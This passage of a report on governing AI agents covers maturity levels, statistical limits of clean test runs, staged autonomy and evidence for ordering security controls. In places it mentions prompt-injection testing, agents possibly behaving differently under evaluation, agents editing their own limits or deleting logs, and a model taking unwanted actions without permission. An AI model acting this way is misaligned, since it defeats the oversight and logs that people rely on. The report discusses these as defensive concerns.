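The model averages these credits, giving triple weight to capabilities where a weakness could do the most harm and double weight to the middle group, and converts the average to a score out of 100. Every 12.5 points is worth one stripe. *Gates* then set minimum requirements that a high score elsewhere can't replace:

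| Stripes | Minimum score | What the gates require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | 12.5 | A documented purpose, instructions for running the agent, described tools and no exposed secrets |
| 2 | 25 | Adequate safety measures, including limits on runs, control of consequential actions and isolation of generated code |
| 3 and 4 | 37.5 and 50 | The developer's own runs demonstrate the safety behaviours |
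| 5 and 6 | 62.5 and 75 | A public test suite or the assessor's own tests demonstrate them |
| 7 | 87.5 | A party independent of the developer and the assessor demonstrates them |

A score of 55 is enough for four stripes, but an agent gets at most two if the assessor has only read its code.

### What happened with 30 public agents

Naik and colleagues applied the model to 30 public agent repositories on GitHub, each written mainly in Python and with at least 500 stars. They examined only code and documentation, without running the agents, so no agent could get more than two stripes. Fixed programs collected the evidence, three language-model judges rated each capability, and ordinary software calculated the levels.

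The judges gave only 18 of the 30 a definite level, one stripe for 17 and two for the other. They couldn't settle the remaining 12, placing nine between zero and one stripe and three between one and two. For all 12, the missing information was in the repository, but in a file or section the judges hadn't seen. They saw a median of 11 files per repository, whereas the median repository had more than 130.

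The most common safety shortfalls were in isolating generated code (16 repositories) and controlling consequential actions (15). Six of the seven agent frameworks in the sample failed the safety gate, three of them only because a safeguard, such as approval or a step limit, was off by default. So a company that builds on a framework should check which safeguards are on in its own copy, because a list of features won't show that.

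Of the 22 releases that passed the lowest gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one required capability. Naik and colleagues plan to require code evidence for nearly all gate capabilities in the next version. That rule would have lowered 12 of the 30 levels already assigned.

To test whether the levels were repeatable, the researchers gave the same files to new panels of judges. The level was the same for 27 of 30 repositories. In another comparison, which used new judges and, for most repositories, a different selection of files, only 11 of 22 levels matched. That is no better than chance, because most agents were at one of two levels.

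In that second comparison, the two panels still gave the same rating 84% of the time when both rated a capability. They differed in which capabilities they could rate at all, and a single unrated capability at a gate was enough to change the level.

Naik and colleagues acknowledge that they both developed the method and ran the evaluation, and that they revised the rules after seeing results from the same 30 repositories. Under the earlier rules, 26 would have had one stripe and four would have had two. All the judges came from one family of models, no human rated the agents, and the repositories weren't a representative sample. Nobody has calibrated the thresholds or tested whether more stripes mean fewer failures, and the researchers write that any such claim would be unsupported. They also advise against using a level as a certificate or as grounds for accepting an agent for deployment.

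### Why self-assessed levels are fragile

A company that rates itself usually chooses the evidence too, so the resulting level could be wrong even if all the evidence is accurate. For example, the team behind the customer-service agent might show an assessor the refund limit in the payment system but forget to mention the agent's account with the courier.

The AgentStripes result is only indirect evidence about this. Its judges were language models with a strict limit on reading, which most companies don't use for their own assessments, and they couldn't ask for a missing file as a human assessor can. But other frameworks offer no better evidence of consistency. None of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents that Naik and colleagues examined has reported results on how well assessors agreed on its levels.

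A company can make its own assessment more reliable without buying anything. Before anyone assigns a rating, someone outside the team should list the required evidence, starting with the agent's actual permissions. Two people can then rate the agent separately from that list and discuss where their ratings differ. If they can't check a requirement, they should record it as unknown and give a range, such as "level 1 or 2".

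The report should also include the version, the date and the assessor's relationship to the agent. Under the AgentStripes rules, a result applies only to the version assessed. Ratings based on runs also lapse when the underlying model changes, and even an unchanged agent needs a new assessment after twelve months.

### What a clean test can show

Tests are stronger evidence than documents, but a test without failures doesn't prove that failures are impossible. Suppose an agent has a fixed probability *p* of a serious error in each run and the runs are independent. The probability of no errors in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5%:

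(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound. If the true error rate were higher than this bound, a clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. (This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the team believed beforehand.)

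| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate, with 100 refunds a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | about 16,000 |
| 20 | 14% | about 5,100 |
| 100 | 3.0% | about 1,100 |
| 300 | just under 1% | about 360 |
| 3,000 | just under 0.1% | about 36 |

Running five stop drills can reveal faults, but five successes are weak evidence of how reliable the switch is. Similarly, 300 clean runs support the claim that a problem occurs in under 1% of runs, not that it never happens.

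Repeating a test case adds less evidence than running a new one. For prompt injection, AgentStripes requires at least 20 different attacks with five repetitions each. If all 100 runs were independent, a clean result would give an upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate. But an agent that resists an attack once will probably resist it again, so for new attacks it is better to count only the 20 different ones, which gives a bound of 14%.

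The team also has to choose the number of runs in advance and report every batch. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If the team runs ten such batches and reports only the best one, there is about a 40% chance that the reported batch has no failures. One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. If the team then fixes the fault, the agent is a new version and the count should start again.

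### Why the calculation fails against attackers

The 3/*n* calculation assumes that future runs resemble the tested ones. That may be roughly true for ordinary mistakes, since next month's customers will probably ask for much the same things. But an attacker looks for an unusual input that works, then uses it again.

Suppose one wording in 10,000 makes the refund agent pay a stranger every time. A test of 300 randomly chosen wordings has a 97% chance of missing it, and a test of 3,000 still has a 74% chance. The team would correctly report a failure rate below 0.1% for random wordings. But an attacker who finds that wording, perhaps by practising on a similar agent, can then succeed every time. Published tests of injection defences show the same gap between fixed and adaptive attacks.

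Agents may also behave differently during an evaluation, and small changes in wording can affect the results of current evaluations, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Five Eyes guidance published in May by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies.

The percentage of attacks an agent blocks from a fixed list can be misleading. It is more informative to report, for example, that three testers who knew the defences spent two weeks trying to get an unauthorised refund and failed. Their failure doesn't guarantee that a real attacker would fail, so the decision to give an agent more freedom should also depend on how much the company would lose if one succeeded.

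### From read-only to autonomous

AWS recommends *progressive autonomy*, which means starting with agents that change nothing or need approval for each change, then loosening the limits as the organisation gains confidence and better security. ASD's ACSC similarly recommends a phased introduction, with continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's access and when to cut it back. Neither gives numbers for when an agent is ready. Here is an example for the customer-service agent, with invented thresholds:

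| | Read-only | Supervised | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Look up orders and recommend refunds | Prepare refunds that a person approves | Refund up to $200 alone, with a daily limit of $5,000 |
| Conditions for entry | An owner, its own account, usable logs and a tested stop | 300 recommendations without a serious error, and limits enforced by the payment system | 3,000 proposed refunds without a serious error, and an independent test of the limits and the stop |
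| Trial period | At least a week | At least 30 days | First 30 days with a daily limit of $1,000 |
| Who decides | The owner | The owner and the head of security | The same two, with the finance director |

Read-only is AWS's Scope 1 and supervised is Scope 2. The autonomous agent would be at Scope 3 or 4. (Confusingly, AWS calls Scope 3 "supervised agency".)

Logging must be in place before the first stage because the company needs the logs to judge the trial. AWS's *Securing Multi-Agent Agentic AI Systems* also lists audit and logging as an immediate requirement for deployment. The team should decide what counts as a serious error, such as a refund to the wrong customer, before the trial starts, so that it isn't tempted to reclassify an awkward case afterwards.

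At 100 refunds a day, the supervised trial takes 30 days to reach 3,000 proposals. If none contains a serious error, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 0.1%, or about three serious errors a month. At $200 each, they would cost $600 a month, which the company can probably accept.

That calculation assumes the reviewers notice every error. If they approve by habit, 3,000 approvals are almost no evidence of a low error rate. The company can test the reviewers by adding some plainly wrong refunds, as in the procurement workflow. If reviewers catch a fraction *d* of these, and real errors are about as hard to spot, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). If they catch half, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%.

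A supervised trial may also attract fewer fraudsters than an agent that pays without asking for approval. This is a reason to start the autonomous stage with a lower daily limit and to watch for repeated claims, even after a perfect trial.

The same error rate could be disastrous for the coding agent. If it carried out 50 tasks a day with access to production and deleted the database in 0.1% of them, the company would lose its database about every 20 days. The company should therefore give the agent more freedom one action at a time and keep some actions supervised permanently. The agencies recommend that agents never carry out high-impact actions without a person's approval. The *Security Autonomy Matrix*, a guide for security teams that use AI, recommends recording such decisions in a table with a row for each workflow. It also suggests widening the AI's autonomy as trust in it grows.

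The agencies are more cautious than AWS and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. On a strict reading, an agent that handles customers' details and money would stay read-only or supervised. A company could argue that small refunds to the original payment card, with a daily limit, are low-risk. That would be harder to argue for access to a production database, however many clean runs the agent had.

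### Who may promote or demote

An agent's owner often benefits from its speed, so someone who doesn't should share the decision to promote it. Anyone on duty should be able to demote the agent immediately, but restoring its freedom should require the same approval as the original promotion.

Software can also demote an agent. AWS recommends *graceful degradation*, in which a security event automatically leads to more required approvals, fewer permitted actions or a full stop while people investigate. This is safer than waiting for people to meet and decide, and false alarms are less disruptive if the agent can continue some of its work.

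Automatic promotion is much riskier. AWS lists "self-adjusting boundaries" and "autonomous limit adaptation" as Scope 4 features, while ASD's ACSC recommends that agents never change their own privileges. These positions are compatible if software outside the agent makes the adjustments or if the limits only become tighter. If good behaviour alone loosened the limits, an attacker who controlled the agent could have it act normally for a month and then use its new permissions.

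Moving the refund agent back to supervised work also requires staff, because approving refunds at two minutes each would take more than three hours a day. A company that has reassigned its reviewers may be reluctant to demote the agent, or may have people approve refunds without checking them. The company should try the demotion for a day before relying on it. AWS adds that as agents gain autonomy, people spend less time approving and more time auditing and checking controls.

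### What sends an agent back

Evidence from a trial applies to the agent that took part in it. Four kinds of change should prompt a new decision:

| Change | Why the old evidence may not apply | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It may respond differently to the same request | Keep the old model in use while the new one runs read-only on copies of requests |
| New tool | It may let the agent send data out or make lasting changes | Start the tool's actions as supervised, and leave unrelated actions as they are |
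| New data source | It may contain private data or an attacker's instructions | Check the new combination of permissions before the agent uses the source alone |
| Incident | The earlier tests missed something | Stop or supervise the agent until the team understands the cause and has a test for it |

Repeating the full trial after every change would be impractical. If the provider updates the model monthly and a trial takes 30 days, the agent would never leave supervision. The team can instead run the new model on 3,000 saved requests in a day, then supervise the agent for a shorter period. The saved requests can't show how customers will react to different answers, so this works best for changes that don't affect the agent's permissions. If the provider switches models without notice, the company can't keep using the old version during the test, so it should supervise the agent until the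 test is finished.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which OpenAI published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Staff saw failures that the tests before deployment hadn't caught, so OpenAI paused access.

OpenAI then turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to be less inclined to act without permission, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and gave users more visibility and control. It restored access only after making these changes, and again only in a limited form. OpenAI reports that better results on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

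This is one company's account of its own model, and because several safeguards changed together, it can't show which helped most. It does support two parts of the procedure above. Limited access let staff find problems that the earlier tests had missed, and the pause lasted until OpenAI had new tests and safeguards for them. OpenAI also concluded that a test is most useful when its tasks resemble real ones in kind and length. This matters because some problems may appear only after a model has worked for hours.

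### Common failures and how to recognise them

Problems begin when a level becomes a target. If a manager's bonus depends on reaching level 3, the easiest way to get there may be to write documents. Naik and colleagues give examples of measures that exist only for the score, such as a step limit so high that no run reaches it, or an approval function that approves everything by default. One sign of this is that the level has risen but the agents' permissions and test results haven't changed. Another is that most of the evidence dates from the week before the assessment. Asking when a control last blocked something will often reveal the problem, although a control against rare events may have had nothing to block.

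Annual reviews fail when agents change between them. If an agent changes every week, the version the assessor reviewed is in use for only one week of the year. A difference between the version in the report and the one now running shows that the review is out of date. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose permissions nobody checks after launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on it, and an attacker who compromises one minor tool can use the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. Software can compare the current model, tools and permissions with the approved list every day, leaving the annual review for questions that need discussion.

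Some companies keep a control's settings where the agent can edit them. A coding agent, for example, might be blocked from running forbidden commands but able to edit the file that lists them. The access can also be indirect, as when an agent is allowed to merge code into the repository that holds its own rules. In another of the agencies' examples, an employee asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.

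It is a warning sign if the agent's account, or any other account it can use, has permission to change the agent's limits, approval rules or logs. ASD's ACSC recommends isolating agents so that they can't write to logs, and holding any request to delete audit records until a person has reviewed it. A team can test this by instructing the agent to raise its refund limit to $201 and delete the record of the attempt. Both actions should fail, and the attempt should appear in a log that the agent can't access.

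## What evidence supports one order over another

People often defend an order of controls with evidence for a different claim that is easier to prove. If an agent tries to raise its refund limit to $201 and fails, that is good evidence that the limit works, but it doesn't show that the invented company was right to build the limit before something else. A consultant might tell the company to work through the steps to level 3 in sequence because sandboxes stop most attacks in tests and companies at level 3 have 60% fewer incidents. Both claims could be true, and another sequence could still be better.

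| Claim | Evidence it needs | What exists for agents |
|---|---|---|
| A control works in a test | The same agent attacked with and without the control, by people who know about it | Many tests of prompt injection defences, far fewer of approvals, logs or stop mechanisms |
| The control lowers losses in use | Similar companies or business units with and without it, preferably chosen at random | Mostly companies' reports on their own products |
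| Organisations at higher levels suffer fewer incidents | Levels assigned first and incidents counted afterwards, with allowance for other differences | Simulations, interviews and very small comparisons |
| One order beats another with the same controls | Total losses during the introduction, under at least two orders | Apparently nothing |

Evidence for one row doesn't automatically support the next. *DEMM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for the records that agents leave behind, cites an example from coding. David Rein had software maintainers review 296 AI-written changes. Their acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated tests' pass rate for such work. That comparison concerned quality, but security tests have the same problem, since customers and attackers don't behave like test cases.

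### Tests of several controls at once

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, tested a whole set of rules by comparing agents with and without about 5,200 characters of operating procedure in front of each task. The agents worked in CHI-Bench, a simulated healthcare workplace with 20 applications and 87 tools. The procedure raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 24% to 40% on requests for an insurer to authorise treatment in advance, but it made Gemini 3.1 Pro worse at reviewing requests on the insurer's side. With a smaller open model, the full procedure gave no reliable benefit, while one sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved raised the number of completed tasks from two to four out of 20.

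These samples are small (the rise from 24% to 40% is four more tasks out of 25), and the outcome measured is completed work, not security. Still, if a control helps one model and hinders another, it can't have a fixed place in an order. That problem is probably worst for rules written into a prompt, whereas a refund limit in the payment system blocks refunds above the limit whichever model is used.

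*Beyond Autonomy* (2026) reports a larger test, with 537 tasks, of a system that applies more checks to riskier work. The system completed 88.9% of tasks, compared with 85.2% when every task got the full set of checks, and cost less than half as much. The share of high-risk operations that went ahead without review was about the same, at 0.5% and 0.6%. The full checks caused timeouts and needless interruptions on simple tasks. These results support matching controls to risk, although a count of reviews doesn't show whether the reviewers stopped anything harmful.

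The same paper includes an *ablation*, in which researchers remove one component at a time from the complete system. This measures what each control adds when all the others are in place. In the earlier example, filter A saved 120,000 euros a year as the first control and 24,000 as the second. An ablation would measure only the 24,000, so it can help a company decide which control to drop but not which to build first.

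### The simulation behind the AAGMM

There is little direct evidence that higher maturity levels bring fewer incidents. Among the models that Naik and colleagues reviewed, one rests on a single practitioner's account of four months' work, and another was used to compare two companies. An interview study placed 12 companies on a six-level scale. Nobody had yet applied AI-ZTMM in an organisation.

The most impressive figures come from *Governing the Agentic Enterprise* (Acharya, 2026), which introduces the Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model (AAGMM), with five levels and 12 governance domains. It mainly addresses sprawl, such as duplicate agents, agents without an owner and permissions that grow over time. Acharya ran 750 simulations across five business scenarios and the five levels, or 30 for each combination of scenario and level if they were evenly divided. Compared with level 1, simulated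 organisations at levels 4 and 5 had 96.4% fewer risk incidents, 94.3% less sprawl and a 32.6% higher rate of effective task completion.

These percentages describe simulated organisations, which benefit from a higher maturity level only through rules that a programmer wrote. The rules may produce the benefit indirectly, for example if a higher level leads to more frequent reviews, which find more ownerless agents. The benefit of governance is therefore an assumption, and its estimated size is only as reliable as the numbers in the rules.

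A simulation can easily show a large benefit if its programmer chooses what share of problems each maturity level catches. Suppose the programmer assumes that 100 problems arise each month, and that a level 1 company catches 10% of them and a level 5 company 90%. The level 1 company will have about 90 incidents a month and the level 5 company about 10, which is 89% fewer. This result follows from the assumptions and can be calculated without running the program.

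Statistical tests don't make such a result more trustworthy. Acharya reports *p* < 0.001 and effect sizes above 2.0 between all levels. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the levels had no effect, and it shrinks as the programmer adds runs. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical variation between runs:

*d* = (mean<sub>1</sub> − mean<sub>2</sub>) / standard deviation.

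In a simulation, the programmer also decides how much the runs vary. If the incidents in the example above occur independently and at random, the standard deviation is about 7 and *d* is about 11. An effect that large would be extremely unusual in medicine or psychology, but here it only means the programmer assumed a big difference and little noise.

A simulation can reveal something new if its rules are well supported and their combined result isn't obvious. For example, if someone had measured how quickly companies at each maturity level find ownerless agents, a simulation could use those measurements to estimate the effect on a fleet of 500 agents. Naik and colleagues describe the AAGMM as validated only by simulation, so its 96.4% figure shouldn't be used as a forecast. The simulation also compares companies at different levels, not different routes between those levels.

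### The healthcare simulation

Prakash, Lind and Sisodia (2026) are much more open about their assumptions in *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare*. Their framework has five layers: a register of agents, coordination between agents, limits on patient data, enforcement with a kill switch, and a process for retiring agents. They simulated a small, a medium and a large hospital organisation for six months under four conditions: no governance, a register only, a light version of NIST's general AI risk framework, and all five layers. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 12,000 runs. The full framework reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance.

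The researchers chose how often each of seven kinds of problem occurs and what share each form of governance detects. They gave the full framework detection rates of 78% to 92%, and the light NIST version 25% to 50%. They also assumed that the full framework would be 50% effective in the first month and 97% effective by the sixth, which averages about 78%. Multiplying the full framework's assumed detection rates by this average gives 61% to 72%. In the simulation, the full framework detected 62% to 74% of problems. The slightly higher figures make sense because the number of agents grows, so more problems occur in the later months, when the framework is more effective.

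The main result is therefore close to a restatement of the inputs. The advantage held in tests where problems became more common or the number of agents grew faster, but a system that catches the same share of problems will show nearly the same percentage reduction however many problems there are.

Their test of slower adoption is more informative because it is about timing. When the introduction of governance stalled partway, the medium organisation had 0.186 incidents per agent per month instead of 0.111. Prakash and colleagues write that stalling erases about 80% of the benefit, but the loss appears smaller from their figures. If 0.111 is a 60% reduction, the rate without governance is about 0.28, so the stalled version still reduces incidents by about a third, which is more than half of the full benefit.

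The simulation study also recommends investing first in revoking credentials and logging tool calls, because these had the largest effect sizes. In the medium organisation, the median time to revoke a credential was 3.1 days under the full framework and 15.5 days under the light NIST version. The full framework was designed to revoke credentials quickly, and in the simulation it did. To justify putting revocation first, a company would need to know how many incidents faster revocation prevents, which this result doesn't show.

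The paper's maturity model can't provide that evidence either. Incident rate is one of the seven measures it uses to assign a level. An organisation can't reach level 2 with more than 0.10 incidents per agent per month, so organisations at higher levels have fewer incidents by definition.

Prakash and colleagues say that their results are projections, not observed performance, and that nobody has calibrated the probabilities against real hospitals. Their program could be adapted to compare orders, for example by adding the register first in one set of runs and enforcement first in another. The results would still depend on their assumptions, but they would show which assumptions need to be measured.

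An order can also come from a scoring formula. Telukunta and colleagues propose an index that gives most of the weight to an organisation's weakest layer, and they conclude that a company should fund that layer first because this raises the index fastest. Suppose the invented company's weakest layer is the one that covers groups of agents. Under this rule, the company would fund that layer before dealing with the coding agent, even though its three price agents can read only public web pages.

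### What counts of incidents leave out

Incident records at least describe things that happened. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, lists more than 7,000 disclosed cases with their dates, severity and OWASP categories. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition of OWASP's own report on agents listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition ties nearly every category to published vulnerabilities, vendors' advisories or breach reports.

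These records show how prompt injection, excessive permissions and compromised packages have led to damage, so a team can use them to choose realistic attacks for its tests. It is harder to conclude how often each cause leads to damage. For example, OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten categories of agent risk. This means that the technique can contribute to many kinds of failure, not that it causes 60% of them.

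Suppose a public index lists 40 incidents with coding agents and ten with customer-service agents. If companies use 8,000 coding agents and 500 customer-service agents, the rates are 0.5% and 2%, so customer-service agents are four times as likely to have a reported incident, even though they have fewer in total. OWASP's tracker counts advisories for 53 projects, but those counts don't show how many copies of each project are in use.

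Uneven disclosure can distort the comparison further. Developers often publish flaws in open-source coding tools, whereas a company whose refund agent leaks an address may tell only the customer. If 80% of coding incidents and 20% of customer-service incidents become public, there were actually 50 of each, and the rates are about 0.6% for coding and 10% for customer service.

Ranking controls also requires knowing what share of all agents lack each control. For example, if 75% of all coding agents have no sandbox, about 30 of the 40 coding incidents would involve agents without one even if sandboxes made no difference. A count of 30 would therefore not justify recommending sandboxes.

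According to ReversingLabs, OWASP's project leaders wrote in the 2026 list that they can now support their main advice, to limit the damage when a model is fooled, with evidence. The records show that models get fooled. To show that limiting damage works better than other advice, the project leaders would also need information about companies with and without such limits.

New laws may make disclosure less selective. Help Net Security lists deadlines for reporting certain incidents, from four hours under the EU's financial rules to 15 days in California. Each law covers different organisations and events, and a report to a regulator doesn't always become public. The reports would be more useful if regulators also asked how many agents the organisation runs and which controls each one had.

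### Insurance claims and breach studies

Researchers have had longer to collect this kind of evidence for ordinary cybersecurity. Insurers and brokers are well placed to do so because they hold both questionnaires about companies' controls and records of their claims. The broker Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, compared hundreds of completed questionnaires with its claims data. Companies that used automated hardening, in which software applies secure settings to servers and other systems, were about six times less likely to have an incident. Those that patched high-severity vulnerabilities within seven days were about half as likely to have one, although only 24% of companies did so.

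Companies that made wide use of multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login, were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, a surprisingly small difference. Yet *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer et al., Microsoft, 2023) found that it reduced the risk of an account being compromised by more than 99%. Both results can be right, because an attacker who can't get into a protected account may find an unprotected one or exploit a flaw that doesn't require logging in. A control can therefore work almost perfectly on what it protects and still prevent only a small share of a company's losses.

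Woods and Seymour reviewed this literature in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* and found the most consistent support for reducing the number of systems exposed to attackers and for patching quickly. They also found that multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts well but had mixed results for whole companies. None of this research compared the effects of introducing the same controls in different orders.

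There is less evidence for levels than for individual controls. The closest evidence probably comes from the UK's Cyber Essentials, which certifies organisations that have five basic technical controls. The British government reports that organisations with these controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Because the certificate requires all five, that figure doesn't show which one a company should introduce first or how much each contributes. *Prescriptive Zero Trust* (Aiello, 2024) surveyed organisations about their zero trust controls and cyberattacks, and proposed four tiers, each adding capabilities to the one before. When a survey asks about controls and past attacks at the same time, it is hard to tell whether a company had a control before it was attacked or added it afterwards.

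### Why careful companies can make a level look effective

In most of these studies, companies chose their own controls, so the companies that have a control differ from the others in many ways. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 5% chance of an incident each year, while the other half are careless and have a 15% chance. Suppose also that reaching level 3 doesn't change either group's chance of an incident, but 80% of the careful companies reach it and only 20% of the careless ones do.

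| | Share that is careful | Share that is careless | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 80% | 20% | 7% |
| Below level 3 | 20% | 80% | 13% |

Level 3 companies have 46% fewer incidents even though level 3 does nothing to prevent them. An analyst could correct for this by comparing equally careful companies, but carefulness is hard to measure. Automated hardening may have the same problem, since a company that can automate its settings probably has a skilled team that does other things well.

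Other biases can make a good control look useless. Companies often buy security after an attack, so a control may be most common among companies that have already been attacked. A company with good logs will also detect incidents that others miss, so it may appear to have more of them. Insurance claims data avoid some of this bias because they record financial losses, but they leave out losses that are uninsured or too small to claim.

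The lesson about confounding applies fully to agents, but the effect sizes probably don't. Patching works well against known software flaws, but no patch makes a model immune to prompt injection. The benefit of limiting what an account can reach depends less on the type of attack, and it should help whether a person or an agent uses the account. How much it helps is unclear, because an agent may try thousands of actions in the time a person takes to try one.

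Randomised trials avoid confounding because chance decides who gets the security control, and they can be run even in a working organisation. For example, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training, which many companies treat as a basic part of security, on about 19,500 employees of a hospital system. Over eight months and ten simulated phishing campaigns, trained employees fell for the emails only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones.

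### Testing 32 combinations instead of 120 orders

A trial that compared every order of five controls would need 5! = 120 groups. If the expected loss each month depends only on which controls are in place at the time, and not on when or in what order they were added, researchers need to measure only the 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 possible combinations of controls. Every order passes through six of these combinations, from no controls to all five, so researchers can calculate the result of any order from the 32 measurements.

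Three controls are enough to see how this works. The figures here are invented:

| Controls in place | Expected loss per month ($) |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 |
| Permission limits | 40,000 |
| Human approval | 50,000 |
| Classifier | 60,000 |
| Permission limits and approval | 25,000 |
| Permission limits and classifier | 30,000 |
| Approval and classifier | 35,000 |
| All three | 20,000 |

Suppose each control takes a month to introduce. If the company adds permission limits first, then approval, then the classifier, it expects to lose $100,000 + $40,000 + $25,000 = $165,000 before all three are working. In the reverse order, it expects to lose $100,000 + $60,000 + $35,000 = $195,000. The same eight figures give the totals for the other four orders.

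Researchers could measure the combinations by running a *factorial* test in a simulated workplace like CHI-Bench, with fake customers, mailboxes, code and money. In each run, they would switch on a random selection of the five controls and give the agent ordinary work mixed with attacks and chances to make a harmful mistake. Afterwards a program would examine the accounts and databases and add up the damage. The test would use real agents and real controls, so researchers wouldn't have to assume how well each control works, as they do in the simulations of maturity levels.

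A factorial test needs fewer runs than five separate tests because every run provides information about all five controls. Suppose one control lowers the share of runs with serious harm from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 430 runs with the control and 430 without. Five separate tests would take about 4,300 runs, whereas a factorial test could estimate all five average effects with about 860, or about 27 for each combination of controls.

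Comparing orders also requires knowing how controls overlap. Detecting an overlap as large as the effect above takes about four times as many runs, or roughly 3,400. Even that many might not be enough to distinguish two orders with similar totals. Researchers can save some runs by skipping impossible combinations. For example, if software can't review permissions without an inventory, eight of the 32 combinations drop out.

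The main expense would be skilled attackers, who need time to adapt to each combination because a fixed list of attacks would overstate how well the classifier works. Attackers also improve with practice, so the researchers should assign combinations to them in random order. The test should include more than one model, because Johnson and Naimi found that the same procedure could help one model and hurt another. It should also record completed work and the time people spend on approvals, because the safest combination may make the agent useless.

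The shortcut fails if the order leaves a lasting effect. Anomaly detection works better after a year of logs, so a company that began logging early gets more from the same detector. Reviewers who spent months approving harmless requests may keep approving by habit after software has filtered out most of the harmless ones. Researchers can look for such effects by adding the same controls in two different orders and comparing the results.

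### A staggered introduction in one company

Lasting effects are easier to study in a working company. Suppose a company has 12 business units with similar agents and plans to introduce permission limits and human approval in all of them. It could randomly choose six units to get permission limits first and human approval three months later, while the other six get them in the opposite order. The units in each group would start in different, randomly chosen months, so that a new model or a wave of attacks wouldn't affect all of them at the same stage. Every unit would end up with both controls, and the company could compare the two groups' total losses during the rollout.

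Serious incidents are too rare to be the only outcome a trial measures. If a unit has one every ten years on average and the better order halves that rate, researchers would need about 490 unit-years of data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A six-month trial would need nearly 2,000 units in total. An insurer or a large cloud provider might eventually manage that, but the company with 12 units can't.

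The company can measure more frequent events instead. Testers could send every unit the same number of simulated attacks, such as requests for a refund to a test account, and count how many succeed. The company could also compare payments with orders to find mistakes. Counting the incidents each unit reports would be misleading, because a unit that gets better logs first will report more of them. However, simulated attacks are only a substitute for real losses, and unrealistic attacks would make the trial unrealistic too.

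The units may also affect one another. If they share a payment system, a new limit there protects the comparison group too. Managers may refuse to wait for a control they want, and a control required by law can't be delayed. It would be wrong to leave the coding agent's production key in place for three months just to have a comparison. A company should remove known dangers everywhere first and randomise only the steps whose order is uncertain.

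### What dependency and expert judgement can settle

A defender of maturity models could reasonably reply that many steps don't need a trial to justify their place in the order. Infosys' *How enterprises can control AI agent sprawl* argues that without an accurate inventory, a company can't consistently identify owners, review permissions or retire agents it no longer needs. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) sets a stricter rule that agents may only observe and propose until five prerequisites are working and verified, including a catalogue of signed policies and an enforcement point on every path by which an agent could act.

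This argument is convincing where one step is impossible without another. A trial is also unnecessary when a control removes an ability altogether. An agent without a key or any other route to the production database can't delete it, and the company can check that directly.

But dependencies between controls rarely determine a single order. Suppose the company wants an inventory, separate identities, permission limits, human approval and a classifier, and the first three have to come in that sequence. Approval and the classifier can still come at any point, so 20 of the 120 possible orders remain. The requirement to verify enforcement on every path before any agent acts also involves judging whether the harm prevented justifies the delay. It makes sense for an agent that handles payments, but for the agents that read public price lists it might delay useful work for months to prevent very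 little harm.

Expert judgement can narrow the choice further. Experts know how attacks unfold and which projects tend to run late. Their advice is also available now, while a trial might take a year, and by then companies might have replaced the agents it tested. Agreement among several frameworks is some evidence, but weaker than if the frameworks were independent, because their writers read each other's work and sometimes contribute to the same projects. Experts can also be wrong about how much a sensible measure achieves, as the phishing trial showed.

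A trial of the remaining choices may still not be worthwhile for a single company. In the example with three controls, the best and worst orders differ by $30,000, so a $200,000 trial would cost a company more than it could save. If 100 similar companies could use the result, it might save them up to $3 million in total. An insurer, a standards body or a large cloud provider would therefore have more reason to pay for the trial than any one of those companies.
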